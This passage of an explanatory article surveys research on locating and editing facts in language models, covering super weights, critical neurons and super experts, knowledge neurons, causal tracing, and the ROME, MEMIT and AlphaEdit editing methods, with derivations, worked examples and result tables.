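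The experiment is therefore better evidence about training a model's largest weights than about training its super weights. If the ranking supplied the trained positions, the comparison with random positions is also weaker, because the two sets differ in location as well as importance. All the random positions are in down-projections, but only about half of the 100 largest weights are.

The figures for random positions and for LoRA on the down-projections each come from a single run of OLMo-1B, with one random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices). The gain from 60.7% to 64.2% with random positions may not be reliable, because ordinary LoRA, applied to the attention matrices, varied by a similar amount between two of the study's experiments. It scored 66.9% in one but averaged 62.9% over ten seeds in the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 points. The gap between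 64% and 26% is much harder to explain by chance.

It is uncertain why training fails so badly at these positions. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which a large weight produces a large activation, which produces a large gradient and then a large change to the weight. This fits poorly with their use of a version of Adam, which scales each step in a way that should largely cancel out a large gradient. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that such algorithms suppress changes to super weights. The steps may instead have been of ordinary size but had large effects because the weights multiply unusually large activations. Training changed the weights by 8% on average and by 31% at most.

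### Critical neurons and super experts

Two papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, report similar collapses after removing units larger than a single weight. Qin and colleagues studied "critical neurons". They use "neuron" for any output of a matrix, and most of their critical neurons are outputs of down-projections rather than the expanded numbers inside an MLP. Setting one of these outputs to zero has the same effect as setting a whole row of weights to zero, or 8,192 weights in Llama-3.2-1B.

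To find critical outputs, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked all outputs by how much they changed. They then silenced outputs in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 outputs, and 15 of the models needed no more than ten. Silencing three outputs in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, while silencing 45 in Qwen2.5-32B raised it from 7 to 101.

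The collapse can be sudden. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has four critical outputs, Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Critical outputs silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

These may be the same four places where Su and colleagues found super weights in the base version of this model, since those weights write to four different outputs. If so, no single weight in Llama-3.2-1B is indispensable, and the collapse of Llama-7B after one removal is an extreme case. Testing the four weights one at a time would suggest that none of them matters much.

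Partly reducing the outputs gives an editor no finer control. In Llama-3.3-70B, multiplying all seven critical outputs by 0.8 barely changed perplexity, which was 5.52 instead of 5.54. Multiplying them by 0.5 raised it to 6.09, by 0.3 to 2,194, and by zero to 3.85 million. Multiplying by −1, which reverses the sign and keeps the size, raised it only to 26. The size of these outputs seems to matter more than their sign.

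Su and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses which MLPs, called experts, run on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, each with about 4.7 million weights. Removing three particular experts raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three at random raised it only to 8.71. The researchers call experts like these three "super experts". They found one among the 256 experts in Mixtral-8x7B and ten among the more than 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1.

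The damage was greatest when the models had to reason at length. Removing Qwen3-30B-A3B's super experts cut its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 90% to 42% when it answered without extended reasoning. When it reasoned first, its score on a harder set fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but lowered its average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. A model can therefore lose an ability that depends on producing thousands of sensible tokens in a row even when its perplexity rises modestly.

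Much of a super expert's importance again comes from very few weights. Su and colleagues found one super weight in each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts, and all three weights write to entry 940 of the residual stream. Removing only these weights also made the model repeat itself when it tried to solve the equation.

The researchers trace the damage to attention. A head's shares of attention must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which adds little to the result because its value is small. Such a token is called an attention sink. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router sends the first token to the super experts, whose huge activations turn it into a sink. Without these experts, the attention the first token receives falls by about 90% in most layers.

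Super weights in ordinary models may not work in the same way. Yu and colleagues had also suspected a link with attention sinks, but when they removed the super weights, the sinks remained and the models still failed. The sinks may have remained because the super activation in Llama-7B shrank by only 75% and was still large enough to maintain one. If so, something other than the loss of the sink must explain the failure.

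### Why importance does not make a weight editable

A super weight is unsuited to correcting a single fact because the activation it produces is nearly the same for every prompt. Changing the weight can make the model better or worse at everything, but it cannot affect only texts about Mexico's president.

Knowing where the super weights are is more useful for preserving a model's behaviour than for changing it. To keep the super activation from making 8-bit rounding less precise, Yu and colleagues set it aside, rounded the other numbers, and then put it back at its original precision. Ordinary rounding raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, but rounding with this precaution raised it only to 7.80.

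A model can also learn without any change to its super weights. When Subramanian and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention matrices of OLMo-1B, they left every down-projection unchanged, and accuracy on ARC-Easy still rose above the baseline. They then froze the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most and trained the model again. Accuracy averaged 62.8% over three seeds, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA. Changes to other weights could produce the same improvement, so none of the 1,000 positions was individually necessary for it.

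## Where a model keeps a fact

Correcting the name of Mexico's president takes a change to something larger than a single weight, so an editor has to decide which part of the model to change. The obvious choice is the part that stores the fact. Researchers have tried to find it by switching parts of a model off, or by damaging the input and repairing one part at a time, and seeing what happens to the answer. These experiments are often read as showing where a fact is stored, but there are three different claims one could make about, say, the MLP in layer 10:

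- The model stores the fact there, meaning that this MLP's weights contain the link between Mexico and its president.
- The model uses this MLP to recall the fact, so the answer depends on what the MLP computes.
- Changing this MLP's weights changes the answer.

None of these guarantees the others. A model may use an attention head to carry the president's name from one token to another, even though the name comes from somewhere else. A layer that never held the old name can add enough of the new name to the residual stream to outweigh the old one. Researchers can test the second and third claims by intervening in the model, but they have to infer the first.

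### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that express particular facts. They studied a version of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they moved a neuron's value from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and measured the slope of the right answer's probability at each step. The neuron's score is the average slope times the neuron's actual value, which roughly equals the total rise in probability. If the probability of "Dublin" is 30% with the neuron at zero and 50% with it at its actual value, the score is about 0.2.

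A neuron can score highly because it helps with grammar, so the researchers used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that too few prompts shared. They adjusted the cut-off for sharing until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so their reported average of 4.1 is largely a result of that choice.

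Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2%. The method picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so the 29% drop is partly a result of how they were chosen. In a more independent test, on sentences from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.49 when the sentence contained both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.02 when it contained only the first. But the right answer still had about 71% of its original probability without these neurons, so other parts of the model must also have contributed.

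Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing each knowledge neuron's output weights, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times that of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's last layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also edits individual neurons, found by a different technique, but leaves the last layers unchanged because editing them may make the model write worse.

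### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looked for whole layers instead of neurons, and at models that predict the next token. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's view of the subject and then repairs one place at a time:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record the residual stream at every token and layer. The right answer is "Seattle".
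2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer replace the residual stream with the recorded version. Let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.
4. Do this for every combination of token and layer.

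The team used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, could already complete. The noise lowered the right answer's average probability from 27% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points of that loss. Restoring it at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

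To separate the role of the MLPs from that of attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs up to 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the finding concerns a band of middle layers. The decisive token was not always the subject's last. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, it was "Mitsubishi".

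Causal tracing shows which internal states the model uses to produce an answer, but restoring the residual stream at layer 15 might bring back either the answer itself or only the identity of the subject, from which later layers look up the answer. To find out which, the team restored the stream as before but held the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn the subject's identity into facts about it.

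The researchers inferred from this that middle-layer MLPs store facts. They proposed that these MLPs recognise a subject and output its properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The pattern varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models and found that early MLPs mattered most in nearly all the GPT and Llama models, whereas in Alibaba's Qwen models early attention layers had large effects too. Their other tests gave conflicting results about the role of attention. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they restored the residual stream while holding either attention or the MLP to its noisy output. In the layers where the effects were most concentrated, holding attention to its noisy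 output removed only 8% of the recovery, compared with 84% for the MLP. But when they set attention outputs to zero in five consecutive early layers, far fewer of the model's most likely next tokens were related to the subject.

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but their results don't necessarily show this. A model needs attention to combine the tokens of a name like "Space Needle", so blocking it would have the same effect even if attention only identified the subject and the MLPs stored the facts.

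### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues used their findings to design ROME, which edits a fact by making a rank-one update to one MLP's down-projection. On average across many facts, the edits worked best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, which matched the tracing results. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they measured two things at a range of layers. The first was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. The second was how far a ROME edit there raised the probability of a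 new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits within that range still worked on them.

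The 94.7% may mostly reflect ROME's failure in the last layer. Its average score was above 96% in every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing was also a poor guide on rewordings of the edited prompt, a harder test that leaves more room for differences. The choice of layer accounted for 27.9% of the variation on that test, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

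Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, including erasing a fact, strengthening it and getting the model to answer a noisy prompt correctly. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing accounted for at most a further 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. This held even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to be especially helpful. The result was much the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

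Defenders of localisation have some good replies. The experiment compares layers, but tracing also pointed to MLPs and the subject's last token, and Hase and colleagues accept that edits work better there on average. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, in which case the exact layer where the tracing effect peaks should not matter much. And tracing can correctly show where a model uses information even if it doesn't show where to edit. But defenders who make these replies give up the idea that an editor should trace each fact and then change the layer where the effect peaks.

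### Choosing a layer in practice

More recent work suggests that finding a separate layer for each fact gains little. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried a variant of ROME in every layer of three models. On the zsRE question set, GPT-2 XL scored 99.9% on the edited prompts when all facts were edited in the single best layer, and 100% when each fact was edited in its own best layer. The largest gaps they describe were on a set of biographies, where Gemma 3 12B scored 85% with the single best layer and 93% with the best layer for each fact.

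They also compared ways to find a good layer without trying every layer. Their own method calculates the gradient of the loss on the old answer and on the new one for each layer, then picks the layer where the product of the two is largest. The table gives the scores on zsRE.

| Model and test | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, edited prompts | 85% | 97% | 99% |
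| GPT-2 XL, rewordings | 59% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B, edited prompts | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, rewordings | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B, edited prompts | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B, rewordings | 77% | 70% | 88% |

Tracing usually beats choosing a layer at random, though the random figures average only three layers per model. The gradient method does better still on these two tests, but in Gemma its layer scored 77% on locality, compared with 94% for the layer chosen by tracing. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing averaged over many facts can point to a reasonable layer for a model even if tracing a single fact adds almost nothing.

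How well the average works depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had declined. Tracing brought little benefit in a version of Gemma 3 that also handles images. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reliability of 95.2% for editing layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% for editing the last three.

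Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) chooses them separately for each version of a model by tracing 100 facts. In Qwen3, the layer with the largest effect moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a layer chosen for the original model may not suit the version that people talk to.

### Why edits work in the "wrong" place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. If so, the old fact may still be in the weights after a successful edit.

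*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining such cases one at a time. The user enters a prompt. After each layer, the tool multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and lists the ten highest-scoring tokens. It can also run a causal trace, apply an edit and show how the lists change.

When GPT-2 XL was given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first token related to South Africa, "Cape", appeared in layer 39, and "South" became the top-ranked token three layers later. After a ROME edit in layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. Tracing had pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results. The new answer evidently takes a different route through the model from the old one. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that the edit overrides the original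 answer.

The tool also shows that a trace can change with the wording of a question. When Benz and colleagues asked for the Eiffel Tower's location in three ways, the largest effect was in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. If a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the question should not change which layer has the largest effect. These are a few hand-picked prompts, so they do not establish how common such shifts are.

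If an edit can override a fact from elsewhere in the model, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering direction to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seemed to be good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

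Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random sets often did as well as the chosen one. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked as well as training all the attention layers. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. ROME's results in GPT-J raise the same problem for facts. If a successful edit proved that a fact was stored where the edit was made, the model would have to store each fact in almost every layer.

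## Rank-one editing of facts

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on their tracing results. To correct the name of Mexico's president, an editor supplies a subject ("Mexico"), a prompt ("The president of Mexico is") and the new answer ("Claudia Sheinbaum"). ROME uses these to calculate the column and the row of a rank-one update, and it needs no other examples of the fact.

### A matrix as a memory

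ROME treats the list of neuron values that enters the down-projection matrix at the subject's last token as a key that identifies the subject, and the matrix's output as a value that contains what the model retrieves about the subject. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (5, 1) returns the value (2, 5) for the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1) for the key (0, 1). These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in an attention head.

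This matrix has two columns, so it can match two different keys to any two values exactly. With more keys than columns, a matrix can usually only approximate the values. The least-squares solution makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left the down-projection at such a solution.

An MLP can also be seen as a memory in which each neuron has its own key and value, as Benz and colleagues explain. The value is the neuron's column in the down-projection. The knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues fit this view. In ROME, a key is instead a pattern across all the neurons, and a fact need not belong to any one of them.

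ROME can treat any matrix as a memory, so it also works outside transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Finding the key and the new value

To find the key k, ROME runs the model on text that ends with the subject and records the neuron values at the subject's last token, which in GPT-2 XL are 6,400 numbers. These values depend partly on the preceding text, so ROME repeats the run with different short random texts, generated by the model, before the subject and averages the results. Meng and colleagues report using 50 texts in one place and 20 in another. Without these texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Going from 20 texts to 60 made no difference.

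To find the new value v, ROME leaves all the weights as they are and searches for an output that would produce the right answer. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector, lets the rest of the model run, and uses the training algorithm Adam to adjust the vector for up to 20 steps. The search minimises the sum of two quantities:

- the average of −log P(new answer), where P is the probability that the model gives the new answer after the prompt, again with random texts in front;
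- the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's for a prompt such as "Mexico is a".

The second quantity matters because the key identifies Mexico but not the question. The model will use nearly the same key for a question about Mexico's capital, so the new value has to contain everything else the model retrieves there about the country. Checking one general prompt only partly protects that other information. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one text the edited model generated described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this kind of side effect "essence drift".

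### Writing the pair into the matrix

ROME must now change the matrix W to return v for the key k, while changing its outputs for other keys as little as possible. It describes those other keys with a matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over ordinary keys x. Each diagonal entry of C is the average square of one neuron's value, and the other entries show which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, using every kind of token, not only names.

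If D is the change to W, the output for an ordinary key x changes by Dx. The disturbance is the average squared length of Dx, and one can calculate it from D and C alone. The smallest disturbance that still gives the right value for k comes from this new matrix:

W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The column L is proportional to v − Wk, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. The row comes from C⁻¹k, the key after C⁻¹ has reduced its parts along patterns that are common in ordinary text. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number that scales the update so that multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. If this number is very small, the update becomes very large, which is one way a ROME edit can wreck a model.

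The formula comes from a standard method for finding a minimum under a constraint. At the minimum, DC equals Lkᵀ for some column L. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives D = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint Dk = v − Wk then determines L. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change D, because the constant cancels.

The original derivation assumes that W is already a least-squares solution, but this assumption is not essential. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) derives the same formula from the aim of keeping the matrix's old outputs for ordinary keys, whatever they are.

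The effect of the edit also doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes and scales of a model's weights. If someone rotates the residual stream, or multiplies a neuron's value by ten and divides its output weights by ten, the formula still produces an equivalent edited model, as long as the key and value are converted to the new coordinates.

### A worked comparison with a single-weight edit

A small example shows why ROME changes so many weights. Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let C have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and let the key be (1, 1). On ordinary text, the first neuron's average squared activation is therefore four times the second's. W currently returns (1, 1) for this key, and the editor wants it to return (2, 1).

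The missing part of the value, v − Wk, is (1, 0). C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. L is therefore (0.8, 0), and the update has the rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0). The new matrix has the rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 1) and returns (2, 1) for the key, as required.

Other changes to the first row give the same answer for this key. Because C is diagonal here, the disturbance is four times the square of the change to the left weight, plus the square of the change to the right weight.

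| Change to the first row | New value for the key (1, 1) | Disturbance to ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|
| ROME: (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 1) | 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8 |
| Top-right weight only: (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Equal shares: (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Top-left weight only: (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 |

ROME does best because it puts most of the change on the weight where ordinary keys are small, and a little on the other weight. Splitting the change equally does worse here than changing only the top-right weight, so spreading the change over more weights does not help by itself.

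With more neurons, the advantage over changing a single weight can be much larger. Suppose the key has d equal entries of size a, C is the identity, and one output has to rise by r. A single weight must change by r/a, which causes a disturbance of r²/a². If all d weights in the row change equally, each changes by r/(da), and the total disturbance is d × r²/(d²a²) = r²/(da²). This is d times less, or 6,400 times less for a key with 6,400 entries, as in GPT-2 XL. Real keys are uneven and their entries vary together, so the actual advantage is smaller. If C were the identity, a key with only one active neuron would give no advantage.

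Changing a single weight also alters only one output coordinate, whatever the key. That was enough in the example because only the first number of the value had to change. In GPT-2 XL a value has 1,600 numbers, and a new answer will generally require changing nearly all of them. An edit must then change at least one weight in each affected row. It can do so by changing the whole column that belongs to one neuron, as Dai and colleagues did in BERT.

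### ROME's first tests

In 2022 Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 records from CounterFact, each with a false claim for the model to adopt. They edited one fact at a time in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and each edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor. An edit passed if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The false answer did not have to be the model's top prediction, so even the unedited model passed for 22% of the prompts.

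Each record also has two rewordings and ten questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true. For a false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the Louvre would be a neighbour because it is also in Paris. The model passed a neighbour question if it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The table compares ROME with ordinary training of one layer, the same training with a limit on how far each weight may move, the knowledge-neuron method, and MEND, which uses a second network to produce edits.

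| Method on GPT-2 XL | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Training one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Training with a limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, it scored 99.9% on the edited prompts, 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on neighbours, down from 83.0% on neighbours before editing. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits made the new answer more probable than the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompts, but only 63 on rewordings.

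A version of MEND trained on zsRE-style questions handled rewordings better than ROME did. On 10,000 zsRE questions, where the model's top prediction has to be the right answer, ROME scored 99.8% on the edited questions and 88.1% on rewordings, while this version of MEND scored 99.4% and 99.3%. No method's score on unrelated questions changed by more than about one point. Meng and colleagues attribute this to zsRE drawing those questions from all possible facts.

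The ROME paper also evaluated longer texts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with the first vaccine, a detail that was not in the edit. Its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still placed him in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas MEND's edit for Curie moved Millikan to medicine as well. Fifteen volunteers then compared ROME with the limited form of training on 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

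The edits work in one direction. An edit that makes a model name Claudia Sheinbaum as the president of Mexico does not make it answer "Mexico" when asked which country she leads. That question has a different subject, and therefore a different key, so it needs a separate edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME was a research tool for editing single facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it repeatedly to GPT-J and found that performance held up for about ten edits but was declining by the 32nd. They proposed MEMIT, which calculates a large batch of edits together and spreads them over several layers.

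In each layer, MEMIT puts the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁. For each key, a matching column of R holds the part of the value that is still missing. The change to the down-projection is

D = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ = λC

As in ROME, C describes ordinary keys. The term K₁K₁ᵀ adds the new keys to this description, so that edits about similar subjects, such as Mexico and Colombia, do not overwrite each other. With 100 facts, the update is a sum of up to 100 rank-one matrices instead of a single one.

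The formula minimises the total squared error on old and new keys, so MEMIT may match the new values only approximately. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the number λ as setting how strongly the matrix retains old associations relative to new ones.

For a single fact, MEMIT's update has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. It adds only a fraction q/(λ + q) of the missing value, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the worked example q is 1.25, so with λ = 1 the fraction is 56%. The first output rises from 1 to 1.56 instead of 2, and the disturbance is 0.25 instead of 0.8.

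Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical λ. This is close to the average q over ordinary keys in GPT-J, which is 16,384 because the average always equals the number of neurons. For a key with an average q, a single edit would therefore supply about half of the missing value.

MEMIT makes up for part of this shortfall by editing several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J:

1. For each fact, it searches for a change to the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 8, that makes the model give the new answer.
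2. It edits layer 3 so that this layer's MLP contributes about one sixth of the change.
3. It runs the edited model again, measures how much of the change is still missing, and edits layer 4 to contribute one fifth of that.
4. It continues in the same way with a quarter, a third and a half, and layer 8 then aims to supply everything that remains.

If every layer met its target, each would contribute one sixth. The researchers chose an even spread because earlier work had found edits more robust when the weight changes were small. They had to measure again after each layer because editing one layer changes the keys in all later ones.

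The team then inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J, scoring them in the same way as in the ROME experiment.

| Method on GPT-J, 10,000 facts | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Further training | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
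| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME scored no better than a coin toss between the old and new answers, and MEND had almost no effect. Further training changed most answers but made the model's text highly repetitive. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-weight model, where it scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. MEMIT was slow, taking about seven and a half hours for the 10,000 facts in GPT-J, although the code searched for one fact's target at a time and could have searched for many in parallel.

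For small batches, ROME did better than MEMIT on rewordings and slightly worse on neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME storing new values exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods balance the same two aims, preserving old outputs and storing new ones, and introduces EMMET, which stores a whole batch exactly. EMMET performed about as well as MEMIT, which suggests that the choice between exact and approximate values matters less than it might seem.

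### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from old keys

MEMIT always alters some old outputs to produce the new ones, and the damage accumulates when an editor applies one batch after another. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed making only changes that leave the outputs for a sample of old keys unchanged.

This is possible if the old keys leave some directions unused. Suppose a matrix has two columns and the second number of every old key is zero. An edit can then change the second column without changing what the matrix returns for the old keys, because they multiply that column by zero. A new key (1, 1) has a nonzero second number, so the edit can change what the matrix returns for it.

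With thousands of neurons, the unused directions seldom line up with single columns. AlphaEdit finds them from a matrix K₀ of about 100,000 keys, drawn from facts in Wikipedia. It breaks K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the old keys use it. From the directions with an eigenvalue near zero it builds a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along those directions and removes the rest. Any change of the form DP then satisfies DPK₀ = 0, so the outputs for the old keys stay the same. These are the two methods' formulas when an editor applies several batches in turn:

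MEMIT: RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys from earlier batches of edits, and its term penalizes changes that would undo those edits. AlphaEdit does not need the term K₀K₀ᵀ, because P already protects the keys in K₀. The identity matrix I replaces that term and keeps the update from growing too large. P depends only on the model and the sample of old keys, so it can be computed once and reused for every later edit. Adding P to existing MEMIT code takes one line.

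In their main test, Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. Each cell gives the scores on edited prompts, rewordings and neighbouring subjects, in that order.

| Method | Llama-3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8%, 11%, 89% | 16%, 19%, 83% |
| ROME | 64%, 61%, 49% | 58%, 54%, 52% |
| MEMIT | 66%, 65%, 52% | 99%, 96%, 64% |
| AlphaEdit | 99%, 94%, 68% | 100%, 96%, 75% |

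AlphaEdit's benefit depends heavily on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT already changed nearly all the facts, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was on neighbouring subjects. In Llama-3, MEMIT failed on about a third of the edits. Llama-3 also kept its scores on six general language tests after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but its scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the editing scores but found that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

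AlphaEdit's proof that old outputs stay exactly the same covers only the keys in the sample, and Llama-3's score on neighbouring subjects still fell from 89% to 68%. The Louvre's key, for example, may well resemble the Eiffel Tower's in the directions that an edit uses. Even for the sampled keys, the protection is approximate in practice. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused, and each edit slightly changes the old outputs.

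The protection can also fail when several organisations edit copies of a model and then merge their changes. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL into ten sets of 500 and merged the ten updates with an existing technique that multiplies each by a different matrix before adding them. This put about 14% of the merged update, by size, outside the unused directions. Edit success was 80%, compared with 97% when one editor made all the changes. A merging rule designed for AlphaEdit restored the protection and recovered most of the lost success.

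### Networks trained to produce edits

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates from formulas. Another approach is to train a second network, often called a hypernetwork, to produce the updates. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which starts from the gradient that ordinary training on the new answer would use. For one weight matrix and one token, this gradient is a rank-one matrix δuᵀ, where u is the weight matrix's input and δ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each of its outputs. In a down-projection, u is what ROME calls the key.

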